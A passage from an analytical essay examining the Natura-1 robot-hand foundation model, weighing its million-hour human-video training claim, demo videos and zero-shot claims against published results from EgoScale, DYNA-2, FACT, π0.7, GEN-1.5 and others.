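Accounts of the total differ. LatePost gives "several million hours" in its headline and subheading, but the article itself puts Natura-1 in the million-hour class. Koetsier gives "over a million hours of human experience, plus language, images, and video". One million is the safest figure for the human recordings. The headline figure might include other video, or footage that the company collected and then discarded, or it might just be imprecise.

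Discarding that much would be quite normal. Ma and colleagues began with 104,289 hours from five collections and kept 50,000. They removed stretches in which the hands were out of view, the tracking jumped or nobody was doing anything. They also seem to have aimed for a round total, so not all of the rejected footage was bad. They kept 98% of one collection and 17% of another, so an hour of one dataset may contain several times as much usable footage as an hour of another.

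A model also may not train on all the footage its developers count. The *EgoScale* data contain about 2.25 billion frames, at 30 a second. The main *EgoScale* training run took 100,000 steps with 8,192 examples each, or about 820 million examples. Even if no example was repeated, the model never started a prediction from most of the frames. At that rate, a million hours would contain 108 billion frames, and Natura-1 probably started predictions from only a fraction of them.

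Little has been published about who recorded Nature Will's footage or where. According to LatePost, the company probably reached a million hours faster than any other team in the industry. But it was only nine months old at the launch, so recording all of the footage itself would have required about 3,600 hours a day. If each person produced five usable hours, more than 700 people would have had to record every day, with no time left to train the model. The company seems likely to have gotten a large part of the recordings from somewhere else.

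*HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) describes a collection of one million hours of video of people handling things, although it mixes first-person and third-person footage. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Dyna's recordings came partly from its own operation and partly from data partners. Nature Will may have gathered its footage in a similar way.

The amount of robot data is a more important gap. Jiqizhixin gives no figure, and "limited" could mean almost anything, judging by what other teams used:

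| Model | First-person video, in hours | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | 20,854 | 4 hours, plus 20 to 100 demonstrations for each main test task |
| DYNA-2 | over 1,000,000 | up to 10 hours for each test task |
| *ZimaBlue* | over 120,000, some of it from robots | about 6,000 hours |
| HumanWAM-Goal, by Ma and colleagues | 45,900 | 14,600 hours |
| Natura-1 | 1,000,000 | "limited" |

The intermediate stage of *EgoScale*'s training covered 344 tabletop tasks that both people and robots had performed, recorded with matching cameras. It used about 50 hours of human data and only four hours of robot data. After training on one robot demonstration and 100 human demonstrations of a new task, the model succeeded 88% of the time at folding shirts and 55% at unscrewing water bottles. Versions that skipped either the intermediate stage or the large-scale human pretraining failed.

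Jiqizhixin points out that both *EgoScale* and DYNA-2 still needed some adaptation for each task, whereas Nature Will wants a single round of post-training to be enough for tasks the robot has never practised. Success would be remarkable if that round used ten hours of robot data, but if it used 5,000 hours from hundreds of kitchens and offices, the human recordings might deserve much less of the credit.

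### Evidence that more human data helps

The *EgoScale* researchers pretrained their model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human data. They then measured how badly each version predicted hand movements in 2,000 recordings that they had kept out of training, and found that the error followed a simple formula almost exactly:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(D).

L is the average squared error and D is the amount of data. The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, dropping by about 0.002 each time the data doubles.

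With that correction, the formula gives an error of about 0.003 at a million hours and zero at roughly three million. Zero error would mean that the model always predicts a person's next hand movements exactly. People fold wontons in different ways, so some error has to remain, and the line must flatten before it reaches zero. Natura-1's million hours are close enough to that point that the formula is of little use for estimating how much they helped.

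Robot performance improved along with the predictions. After training on the test tasks, the version with 1,000 hours of pretraining averaged a completion score of 0.30, and the version with 20,000 hours averaged 0.71. The score gives partial credit, for example 0.4 for picking up a pair of tongs. Each method had only about 20 trials on most tasks, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be luck.

The paper's headline gain of 54% in success rate is much more likely to be in percentage points than relative, though the paper doesn't specify which. Points are the better fit for a similar figure in the paper, a gain of over 55% in average completion score from human pretraining. If that gain were relative, the model without pretraining would have scored about 0.46, well above the model pretrained on 1,000 hours. If it is in points, the model without pretraining scored about 0.16, which fits the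 trend. A gain of 54 points in success rate would be a much stronger result than a relative gain of 54% from a low starting point.

### What DYNA-2 gained from a million hours

Dyna used 50 times as many hours of human activity as *EgoScale*, matching the scale of Natura-1. According to MarkTechPost's *Dyna Robotics Introduces Dyna-2* (2026), a summary of the company's technical report, Dyna trained versions of its model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. Each set contained all of the smaller ones and had the same mix of sources. Dyna then gave every version the same robot data for 14 tasks and compared them on real robots. The average scores were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%, respectively.

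The score rose 33 points over three tenfold increases in hours, an average of 11 points each. If the trend continued, it would reach 64% at ten million hours, Dyna's next target, and 100% at about 19 billion hours, a little over two hours from every person alive.

The evidence for extending the line like this is weak. The line rests on four versions of one model, and the steps are uneven, at 8, 17 and 8 points. The last step also depends heavily on one task, turning the key of a lockbox, which the first three versions never managed and the million-hour version did 90% of the time. If that 90% is counted directly in the average, it accounts for more than six of the eight points. The average of the other 13 tasks would then have risen from about 48% to 50%, which is very little for 900,000 extra hours.

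Dyna Robotics describes its progress as smooth and "without hitting plateaus". The results on the other 13 tasks could be read as the start of a plateau, but the lockbox result could mean that more data can suddenly make a task possible after a long period of no progress. Only one of the 14 tasks shows such a jump, so it is hard to tell which interpretation is right.

Dyna also tested how well each version, before any training on robots, could predict the movements in robot recordings. The fitted curve gives a 15% fall in error for each tenfold increase in data. The actual falls for successive tenfold increases were about 3%, 29% and 6%, so here too most of the improvement came between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

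The press release reports a more dramatic rise in success on precise manufacturing work, from 20% to 80–90%, but according to topicqueue this figure is for a single task. Dyna's annotation included 3D hand tracking and estimated action labels, so the model had movements to copy, even though the release emphasises that Dyna trained on "video data alone".

Unlabelled video was still useful. Dyna held the labelled data at 50,000 hours and added another 50,000 hours of video without movement labels. The error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings got slightly worse. The extra video seems to have helped the model apply what it had learned from people to robots, and Nature Will's approach depends most on this kind of transfer. The result also supports Nature Will's decision to train on video and action together.

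The DYNA-2 result closest to Natura-1's purpose comes from a pair of hands with 20 degrees of freedom, the same number as Natura-1's. After about ten minutes of robot demonstrations, the version pretrained on 1,000 hours scored 10% at twisting off a bottle cap, and the version pretrained on a million hours scored 50%.

### Mixed data and varied data

In the *ZimaBlue* experiments, a model trained on 300 hours of data from the test robot had a 36.1% success rate on real-robot tasks that were absent from the training data. Adding data from other robots, for about 6,000 hours in total, raised the rate to 46.1%. Adding 60,000 hours of video brought it to 66.9%, and doubling the amount of video raised it again, to 77.8%. Video therefore accounts for about 32 of the 42 points gained, but it includes robot footage as well as human footage, so only part of the gain came from human video.

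In *ZimaBlue*, the last doubling of the video added 11 points, as much as a tenfold increase added for DYNA-2 on average. The tests are too different to show that *ZimaBlue* has the better method. Scores will rise steeply on a test with many tasks the model can almost do, but will barely change on one with very easy or very hard tasks, even if the added data improves the model.

Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation, where success in unfamiliar conditions rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, from 100 to 50,000 hours. They also found that success rose faster when the extra hours covered new tasks and places than when they showed more of the same ones. A million hours from 50 factories could therefore be less useful than 100,000 hours from thousands of homes and shops. *EgoScale* reports 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks in its data, but there are no comparable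 public figures for Natura-1.

In Ma and colleagues' tests on real robots, human data helped more with tasks the robot had trained on than with new tasks, which are the ones Nature Will cares most about. When they trained a robot on four tasks and then changed the tablecloth and the lighting, pretraining on human data raised average success from 2.5% to 67.5%. On 20 tasks without any task-specific training, success rose from 20.0% to 30.5% when they added 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

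Natura-1 adds a single data point to this evidence. Nature Will presumably has scores for several sizes, since it scaled up in steps. But press accounts give scores only for the finished model, and it is unclear whether the company has published a scaling curve. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Natura-1 would have done nearly as well with 100,000 hours.

### Recording with a device in the hand

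People can also record data while holding part of the robot. In the best-known system, UMI, a person picks things up with a handheld gripper that has a camera on it. The camera's view is roughly the same as the robot's, and the jaws are like the robot's own, so the data don't need retargeting. Collecting them costs less than teleoperation because it doesn't require a robot arm. But the person has to work with two jaws, so the recordings don't capture how fingers move.

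Some of the largest robot models use data that are closer to a robot's own experience than head-camera video is. With GEN-0, Generalist AI looked for scaling laws in physical-interaction data, like those that language model developers rely on. By *GEN-1*, its dataset had reached half a million hours, which is half of Natura-1's total, though the two companies count different kinds of data. Generalist reports needing only about an hour of robot data for each of GEN-1's results.

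*ZimaBlue* offers a rough comparison. Its model trained on 120,000 hours of mostly unlabelled video and 6,000 hours of robot data. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, only Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had a better overall result, and it trained on 100,000 hours of what the report calls real-robot data. Some of those hours may come from handheld devices, because the report lists UMI, which uses them, among the ways to collect real-robot demonstrations. The models differ in other ways too, so the data may not fully explain the difference in results.

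Nature Will's recording gloves fall somewhere between a handheld gripper and a head camera. They record finger movements directly and let people work almost normally, though the recordings still need retargeting. If people wore the gloves for most of the million hours, Natura-1 had much better labels than a model trained only on head-camera video. If they wore them for only a few thousand hours, most of its training data probably closely resembled DYNA-2's.

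## What the hands can do

Nature Will gathered its recordings to teach a robot dexterous manipulation, in which the fingers not only grasp an object and hold it still but also turn it, change its shape or use it on something else. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of research up to early November 2026, divides dexterity into eight skills: grasping, turning an object within the hand, using tools, coordinating two hands, operating things with moving parts, handling soft or fragile objects, fitting parts together, and dosing with controlled force.

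AlphaGalileo's *Soft sensor gives robots a better sense of touch* (2026) reports that robot hands have become much better at grasping and pinching, but many still perform finer motions poorly, partly because they have a poor sense of where their fingers are.

A gripper struggles with several of these skills however well a model controls it. Two jaws can pinch a wonton wrapper at one spot, but the rest hangs down, whereas a palm and spread fingers can support the whole sheet. A person turns a screwdriver by rolling the handle between thumb and fingers, but a gripper has to rotate the whole wrist, and when the wrist reaches its limit, let go, turn back and grip again. Passing a small object between grippers is also awkward, because both pairs of jaws have to fit on it without colliding. Engineers can often get round these limits with a custom fixture or tool, but they have to find a new solution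 for the next job.

### Six trained tasks

LatePost lists six abilities that Nature Will's task videos demonstrate, apparently in the same order as the tasks. The first task, wrapping wontons, tests the handling of soft objects. The wrapper tears if the fingers pull too hard and comes open if they pinch too lightly. The video lasts 1 minute 12 seconds, which is slow for a cook but respectable for a robot. The robot has to fold the wrapper around a filling, and in December DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots.

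Making tea tests how well the hands coordinate tools. The pot also gets lighter as it empties, and the hand has to keep tilting it to maintain the flow. LatePost links the yoghurt bowl to long-range planning, presumably because the hands have to add the ingredients in a sensible order and can't take them out again. Packing a parcel represents delicate handling, since cardboard flaps spring back and the hands have to close them without crushing what is inside.

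Brush calligraphy is difficult because the hand must control its force continuously. The soft tip spreads as the hand presses down, so the pressure sets the width of the line throughout the stroke, and pressing too hard for a fifth of a second leaves a blot.

The phone film tests precise assembly, and Jiqizhixin describes this three-minute video in the most detail:

1. The robot wipes the screen. A speck of dust left under the film would make a bubble that no amount of pressing removes.
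2. It places an alignment frame, with the film already mounted inside, over the phone.
3. Both hands line up the frame and press it down.
4. One hand braces the phone and frame against a fixture while the other draws out the release film, the backing that keeps the adhesive off the glass, in one continuous movement. If the bracing hand gives way, the whole assembly slides.
5. The fingertips press along the edges and corners to drive out the air.

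Once the frame sits properly on the phone, the film is in the right place, so the hands never have to line up a floppy adhesive sheet by eye. Manufacturers sell such frames to people for the same reason, so it is fair for the robot to use one. But the video is better evidence that the robot can coordinate two hands than that it can position a film to within a fraction of a millimetre.

Nature Will trained the model for all six tasks, so the videos aren't evidence of zero-shot ability. Jiqizhixin presents them as a test of how precise and sustained a skill can become after training. Press accounts don't report how much training each task took or make clear whether one set of weights performed all six. If Nature Will fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, the videos would show something closer to six specialist models than one general model.

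The tasks test endurance, meaning the hands must complete a series of steps without a mistake that ruins the next one. At ten decisions a second, three minutes is about 1,800 decisions. If each of the five steps in the phone video succeeded 90% of the time, the whole task would succeed only about 60% of the time.

Other companies have trained robot hands to do work at least as delicate. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026), published a week before the Natura-1 launch, describes a hand from Agilink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. With guidance from a master embroiderer, the hand learned to split strands of silk, thread a needle, stretch fabric across a frame and stitch. Natura-1's six tasks stand out more for their variety, from pouring liquids to folding dough, than for the difficulty of any one of them.

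### What an unedited video can prove

According to Jiqizhixin, the six videos are continuous, run at original speed, and show the robot working without human intervention. Each condition rules out a common way of making a robot look better than it is. Cuts let a company join the good parts of several failed attempts. Speeding up the footage hides long pauses and makes hesitant movements look fluent. If a person can straighten the phone or pick up a dropped spoon, the robot doesn't have to deal with its own mistakes.

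Viewers can check some of these conditions themselves. Sped-up pouring looks wrong because gravity sets how fast tea falls from a spout, and a cut usually makes something jump. Viewers have to take the company's word that nobody off camera was steering the hands with a pair of gloves, though there is no particular reason to doubt it. The conditions aren't unusual; Generalist, for example, labels every video on its home page "1x speed, fully autonomous".

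Even a genuine video doesn't show how many attempts came before it. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one good take in ten attempts. If Nature Will filmed each task exactly once, six successes would be strong evidence of a high success rate, because a model with an average success rate of 60% would succeed at all six less than 5% of the time. If it filmed each task until it had a good take, the videos show only that success is possible. Press accounts give no success rate for any of the six tasks and don't explain how the company chose the takes.

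The scene matters just as much, because a model can learn a routine for one table, lamp and brand of teapot, then fail when somebody moves the pot ten centimetres. Researchers usually test for this by changing the starting positions between trials and counting every trial. A single video can show only one arrangement, and the one in the phone film video includes a fixture that somebody had to put there.

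The robotics company Dexterity has published the sort of figure that a video can't provide. It analysed a random sample of 854 occasions on which its working robots used force sensing to fit a box into a gap, and reports 81% success, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 86%. The median placement took 4.55 seconds. A film of a typical success would look perfect, and nobody watching it would guess that the robot backs off and tries something else about one time in five. (Dexterity calls these cases decisions, not failures, which is generous.)

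Outsiders have little besides test scores and demonstrations to judge Natura-1 by, though Nature Will's team told LatePost that these are the least important things about it.

### Whether Natura-1 can feel

Natura-1 probably has no sense of touch, although pinching dough, bracing a phone and pressing a brush all depend on force. Jiqizhixin's article and a one-line notice from DoNews both list language and vision as the model's inputs and don't mention touch. Both may well draw on the same company material, so the DoNews notice adds little evidence.

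A hand can apply force without measuring it. Joint controllers usually behave somewhat like springs, so if the model commands a fingertip to a position slightly inside an object, the finger presses on the surface with a force of roughly

F = k · (x_target − x),

where x is the fingertip's actual position, x_target is the commanded one and k is the stiffness of the controller. With a stiffness of half a newton per millimetre, a target four millimetres below the surface produces two newtons, about the weight of a small apple or two. A model can learn from demonstrations how far to overshoot for each job without ever representing force as such.

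In several of the six tasks, the effects of force are also visible on camera. A brush stroke widens, dough dents, and an air bubble under a phone film shrinks. Success at these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the hand can sense touch.

The motors could in principle provide a sense of force, since a motor has to work harder when a finger meets resistance, but in most robot hands this works badly. 1X's *NEO's Hands* attributes this to the gears, which commonly have ratios of 100:1 or 200:1. Such gears multiply the motor's force at the finger, but they greatly reduce a light push on the fingertip before it reaches the motor, and friction hides most of what is left. 1X has an interest in this explanation because it is promoting a hand that avoids the problem, but the physics is sound enough.

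There is good evidence that touch helps robot hands. In 600 real-world trials reported in *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a touch-sensing hand clearly outperformed versions without touch on complex tasks. But a model like Natura-1 learns mostly from people, whose cameras don't record force. *FACT*, a project from October 2026, is more directly relevant to whether the missing force data matters.

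### What force measurements added in FACT

In *FACT*, Cao, Hong and colleagues (2026) recorded about 2,000 hours of data from about 1,000 people, who wore tactile gloves and three cameras while doing 1,000 different tasks. Each glove has 12 pressure sensors on every fingertip and 60 on the palm. To convert the raw readings into newtons, the researchers pressed an inflatable bladder against the glove at known pressures and multiplied each pressure by the sensor's area. They pretrained a model on these recordings and 100 hours of robot data.

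The model plans in two stages. A large network predicts the coming video, the paths of points on the hands, and a rough series of movements. It generates the movements by removing noise, as in the flow matching described earlier, but stops when 40% of the noise is left. A much smaller network then removes the rest while predicting the forces at all ten fingertips, so that the planned movement and the expected force can influence each other. Each series covers 0.8 seconds. Every 0.2 seconds, the small network uses new touch readings to revise the movements the robot hasn't yet made.

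The researchers tested their model on two hands with 22 joints each and force sensors in the fingertips. For each of ten tasks, they fine-tuned the model on ten robot demonstrations and 90 human ones, then ran ten trials with the objects in varying positions. The model averaged a 41.4% success rate on the seven pass-or-fail tasks. T-Rex, an earlier model that also uses touch, averaged 8.6% after training on the same demonstrations, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 averaged 1.4%. The comparison with π0.5 is not very fair, because that model has no touch input and can output only 32 numbers at a time. To fit that limit, the researchers had to compress each hand's 22 joints into ten values.

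They also pretrained one version of their own model without the human force measurements and another without any human data:

| Task | Human data with force, plus robot data | Human data without force, plus robot data | Robot data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferring liquid with a pipette | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Unscrewing a test-tube cap | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Flipping open a small tube's cap | 50% | 10% | 0% |
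| Tying shoelaces | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffling cards | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Holding three objects in one hand | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Removing a screw | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Harp, clean notes out of 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Xylophone, clean notes out of 10 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Turning a pipette's volume dial, trials out of 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Each task had only ten trials, so most of these differences, such as four successes against two at pipetting, could be luck. But eight against none at the test-tube cap would be very unlikely by chance, and the version with human force data did better on most tasks. Over the seven pass-or-fail tasks, it succeeded in 29 of 70 trials, compared with nine for the version without that data and five for the one trained only on robot data. Holding several objects at once was the only task where force measurements made no difference.

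The failures help to explain the pattern. When the robot ties a shoelace, its fingertips sometimes close beside the lace instead of on it. The camera images don't show the miss, so a model without force feedback continues the tying motions with an empty hand. When the robot shuffles cards, too much thumb pressure sends them flying, and too little lets half the deck slip out. Similar mistakes can happen when wrapping wontons or peeling the backing off a phone film.

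The model seems to need to learn what force a movement will cause, as well as sense touch. When Cao and colleagues stopped training it to predict future force but kept the touch readings, average success on the same seven tasks fell from 41.4% to 14.3%, and the robot didn't produce a single clean note on the harp.

These results suggest a weakness in Natura-1 if its million hours of human data include no force measurements. Even the version of *FACT* trained without human force data had force readings from robots, so a model that relies on vision alone is arguably worse off. But Natura-1 trained on 500 times as many hours of human activity, which might partly make up for the missing force data.

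*FACT* allows a rough estimate of how much force data helps. Cao and colleagues trained versions of their model on 100 to 2,000 hours of recordings and measured prediction error on held-out recordings. At 2,000 hours, the error was 0.036 without force data and 0.031 with it. A straight line on a logarithmic scale between their smallest and largest runs suggests that about 500 hours with force data do as well as 2,000 without. At that ratio, a million hours without force data would be equivalent to about 250,000 hours with it, far more than the 2,000 in *FACT*.

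That probably overrates plain video. Force data lowered the error at 2,000 hours by only 14%, but raised the success rate on the test-tube cap from zero to eight in ten. An error averaged over many recordings barely reflects the brief moments of contact on which a task depends, and more footage of those moments may not help if the important part is invisible. Nature Will could test this by adding glove-measured force to part of Natura-1's pretraining, and it already makes its own recording gloves.

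### The state of the hardware

Good hands have become much cheaper. According to Pei, the long-established Shadow Dexterous Hand costs over $100,000, while a recent hand with 22 degrees of freedom costs about $6,500. Simple hands with six degrees of freedom cost under $1,000. Market trackers cited in the survey put Chinese shipments at about 19,000 hands in 2025 and forecast 70,000 for 2026.

Natura-1's hand has 20 degrees of freedom, which is typical, as the leading designs are converging on 20 to 22. But manufacturers count differently. Some include joints that move only when another joint moves. One widely used hand has 12 joints, but a controller can move only six of them independently. It is unclear which count Nature Will uses.

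Extra joints help up to a point. In a study of 1,827 factory procedures, Xiaomi found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15% to 38% higher rates of stable grasping than hands with six to 15, with diminishing returns above 23. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21 joints, so it had an interest in the result. Researchers used to compare hands by how many of 33 standard human grasps they could form, but Pei notes that this test no longer separates good designs from bad ones, because some hands costing a few hundred dollars can form all 33.

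Durability is harder to judge from three minutes of video, but a company that wanted to replace a kitchen worker would need to know how long the hand lasts. The maker of the Wuji Hand, which has 20 independently driven joints, claims more than 300,000 grasps. Honda reports 450,000 test cycles for its own hand, 24,000 of them lifting a five-kilogram weight. A hand that closes once every five seconds through an eight-hour shift would reach 300,000 grasps in 52 working days and 450,000 in 78. The open-source ORCA hand ran for 10,000 cycles without failing, which is less than two shifts at that rate. All of these hands might last much longer than their tests did.

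Pei concludes that completing a task isn't enough to show that a robot did it in a physically correct way or is ready for use, and that evidence on long-term reliability remains limited. The survey proposes that developers also record force, precision, damage, the number of human interventions and the robot's response delay. Of these, Nature Will has reported only that no one intervened in the six videos. For the phone film, a fuller record would include how far the film sat from the edge of the glass, how many bubbles remained and whether any of the phones cracked.

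## Following instructions for tasks it was not trained on

Nature Will cares more about zero-shot tasks than about the six tasks it trained the model for. LatePost defines a zero-shot task as one that the developers haven't trained the model for and whose combination of object, scene and instruction doesn't appear in the post-training data. It compares a model that succeeds to a badminton and table tennis player who takes up pickleball on the spot.

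The comparison may be more apt than LatePost intended, since such a player has already practised most of what pickleball requires. Nature Will's definition also allows a lot of practice. Suppose the post-training data covered 30 objects, 10 scenes and 20 instructions, or 6,000 possible combinations. If the team recorded 600 of them, the other 5,400 would count as zero-shot, even if the robot had practised with every object, in every scene and on every instruction. The count also depends on what the team treats as different, such as whether a blue mug and a white one are separate objects, and press accounts don't give Nature Will's criteria.

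A larger gap is that the rule about combinations covers only post-training data, so it doesn't limit what people do in the million hours of recordings. A task that comes up once in every thousand hours would appear 1,000 times in the pretraining data, and one that comes up once in 50,000 hours would appear 20 times. Using these examples is legitimate, since the model is meant to learn from people. But success at such a task shows that a skill has transferred from people to the robot, rather than that the model has worked out something neither had done.

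According to LatePost, some in the industry, including Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, treat zero-shot ability as the sign of a true "GPT moment" for robots. Whether a result is such a sign depends on how new the task is. Putting a familiar bowl on a familiar table would be weak evidence, even if the robot had never tried that combination.

### Grades of novelty

Suppose a robot has learned to put a white mug on one particular kitchen table. A test can depart from this training in several ways, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

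| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Position | The mug starts 20 centimetres further away, with its handle turned round |
| Object | A wine glass replaces the mug |
| Scene | The robot works in somebody else's kitchen |
| Combination of known skills | The robot empties the mug, which it has learned separately, and then puts it on the table |
| Skill | The robot whisks milk in the mug |

Nature Will's definition of zero-shot would exclude a new position alone, because the object, scene and instruction stay the same, but would include every change listed below it. Two companies can therefore both truthfully report zero-shot success even if one has done something much harder.

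Some cases are harder than their grade suggests. For a robot that can unscrew jars, a childproof medicine bottle counts only as a new object, but opening it takes a new skill, pushing down while turning. A mug that starts upside down is graded as a new position, but the hand also has to turn it over.

Whether a task is new also depends on whether the human recordings count as experience. Whisking milk might be new to Natura-1's robot hands, but a million hours of human activity very probably include some whisking. If the recordings count, few household tasks are new skills for Natura-1. Dream Labs uses "zero-shot" for a further kind of novelty, controlling robots its model has never controlled before. Press accounts of Natura-1 describe only one type of hand, so they offer no evidence of whether it can control unfamiliar robots.

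### What Natura-1 shows

Jiqizhixin reports that Natura-1 is meant to follow instructions in unfamiliar scenes and tasks, including instructions with spatial constraints, relations among several objects and negative conditions. The press accounts don't quote the instructions Nature Will used, so the examples here are invented. For "put the mug to the left of the plate", the model has to find both objects and work out whose left is meant and which part of the table that is. For "put the smaller cup inside the larger one", it has to compare the cups before it moves anything. An instruction with a negative condition might be "clear away everything except the mug".

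A robot can appear to follow such instructions without using the words. If there is only a mug and a plate on the table, moving the mug towards the plate is the obvious thing to do. A fair test needs a scene with several sensible actions, so that only the instruction determines which one is correct. An even better test repeats the scene with the same objects in the same places but a different instruction. If the robot then does something different and correct, the change in wording must have caused it.

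The main evidence is the single-take, 29-minute video. Its length limits how much the team could inflate the apparent success rate by publishing only the best take. If the video covers one task a minute and the model succeeds 59% of the time, as in the company's own tests, an average take would contain 17 successes and 12 failures. The best of ten takes would have about 21 successes. Ten attempts at one short task would almost certainly include a clean success.

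Some failures in the video would be reassuring, because a take with none would suggest that the tasks were easier than those in the company's tests. Press accounts don't describe any failures or give the number of tasks.

A single take also can't show how the team chose the tasks. If the researchers tried 100 instructions beforehand and kept the ones that worked, even a first take could look excellent. Letting strangers choose the instructions would address this, and the company could do that when it lets people "play" with Natura-1 in person, as it plans to. The camera probably stays in one room, in which case the video is better evidence about new objects and combinations than about new scenes.

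### How π0.7 handles unseen tasks

Physical Intelligence made a similar claim six months earlier, with much more detail about its tests. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters. All the robots in the experiments have grippers, so the model doesn't have to control fingers. Besides the instruction, it can accept notes on how fast and how well to work, and pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image model generates.

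The researchers tested the models in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. They ran 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in a row, and measured the share of instructions the robot followed correctly. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6.

The researchers then made the wording harder. All three models could put a spoon to the left of a fork, but the older two did much worse when asked for "the fruit on the largest plate". Simple spatial constraints are evidently no longer very difficult for such models, so it would be useful to know how complicated the ones given to Natura-1 were.

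In another experiment, the training data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a separate tub, and the researchers asked for the reverse. A model trained on such data often repeats the behaviour it was trained on, whatever the instruction. The older models struggled for this reason, while π0.7 did significantly better. However, π0.7 needed the generated pictures to succeed at moving food from the microwave back to the fridge.

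The researchers also had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which they had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience steering robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time on their first attempts. The people who recorded the model's training data on a smaller robot often tilted the gripper, but the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms.

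Some tasks were new to every robot in the data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues summarize the success rates as often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60–80% for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. Most of the useful things a person might ask for would need a higher success rate than 60–80%.

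Longer tasks were harder still. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post about the same model, describes telling the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it did part of the job but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the job one step at a time, from opening the air fryer to closing it. Without any new recordings of movements, the researchers then used the spoken steps to train a second model to give the instructions. The robot did about as well with this model as it had with a human coach.

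Coaching a robot through a task step by step makes the task less novel. Loading an air fryer is a new combination of skills, but "open the air fryer" is close to a familiar movement with a new object, and the person giving the instructions has already done the planning. It is unclear whether anyone gives Natura-1 such instructions in the 29-minute video. If someone does, the robot is working less independently than the video's length suggests.

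Ai and colleagues also tested where the ability came from. When they removed the 20% of their robot data with the most varied tasks, performance on unseen short tasks fell substantially. A version trained without a random 20% did significantly better than the one without the most varied data. This is another reason to ask how varied Natura-1's million hours are.

There is no direct comparison between the two models. LatePost reports that Nature Will couldn't test π0.7 or Generalist's GEN-1.5 because neither was openly available.

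### Showing the robot instead of telling it

Some movements are much easier to show than to describe. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) gives the example of pressing two Lego bricks together, and Nature Will makes nearly the same point about finger movements. The difficulty of describing movements limits how much an instruction can convey. "Put the film on the phone" doesn't specify how hard to hold the frame while peeling off the backing, so the model must have already learned that or learn it by trying.

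GEN-1.5 can instead learn from a single demonstration. A person records the task in 3 to 12 seconds, often with a pair of handheld grippers, and puts the recording in the model's memory, which holds about 30 seconds. The rest of the memory holds what the robot is currently sensing. The model can then relate the two through attention, as a chatbot can copy the format of an example in its prompt. Its weights don't change, so it loses the new ability when the recording is removed from memory. This method succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, including opening zippers and jars and taking money out of a wallet.

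Brief fine-tuning does change the weights. In its simplest form, each step of training is

w_new = w − η · ∇L(w),

where w stands for the weights, L measures how badly the model predicts the demonstrated movements, ∇L(w) is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Older robot models typically needed tens of thousands of such steps to learn a task. Generalist used ten, on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. Average success rose to 83%, although the weights had changed by less than 0.15%. On one task, a single step on one minute of data was enough for 66.5%.

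Generalist's home page advertises learning from "as little as 12 seconds" of demonstration. This understates the result, because 12 seconds was the length of the longest demonstration.

Neither fine-tuning on the test task nor putting a demonstration in the model's memory is zero-shot in Nature Will's sense. Fine-tuning trains the model on the task, and a demonstration, though it involves no training, gives the model much more information than a one-sentence instruction. GEN-1.5 and Natura-1 both have a headline success rate of 59%, but this is a coincidence. Generalist measured its figure on ten short tasks with a demonstration for each, while Nature Will used different tests and a robot with fingers.

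The distinction will hardly matter to many customers, who may not mind having to pick up a gripper if they can teach a robot in 12 seconds. But Generalist found that skills from a single demonstration were more brittle than fine-tuned ones, and a demonstration as long as Natura-1's 72-second wonton video wouldn't fit in GEN-1.5's memory. Users can put two short demonstrations in the memory together. In Generalist's example, the robot opened a pencil pouch and then took money out of it, adding movements that were in neither recording.

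Koetsier suggests that if Natura-1 works as promised, the real value in robotics will shift to fitting robots to individual jobs and companies. The rise from 59% to 83% after five minutes of data supports this. If adaptation takes so little data, a factory has little reason to require zero-shot ability for a job the robot will do all year. Zero-shot ability matters more in a home, where the next request may be entirely new.

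### Improvised recoveries

Nature Will's third group of tests, after the trained and zero-shot tasks, covers what the model does when a task goes badly. Jiqizhixin calls the model's ability to recover "emergent", a word researchers usually use for abilities they didn't deliberately train.

Recovering from a mistake often takes no ingenuity. If the hand reaches for a mug and misses, the next camera image shows the mug still on the table, and a model that reaches for mugs whenever it sees them there will reach again. This follows from checking the camera ten times a second, though it looks like persistence to a viewer.

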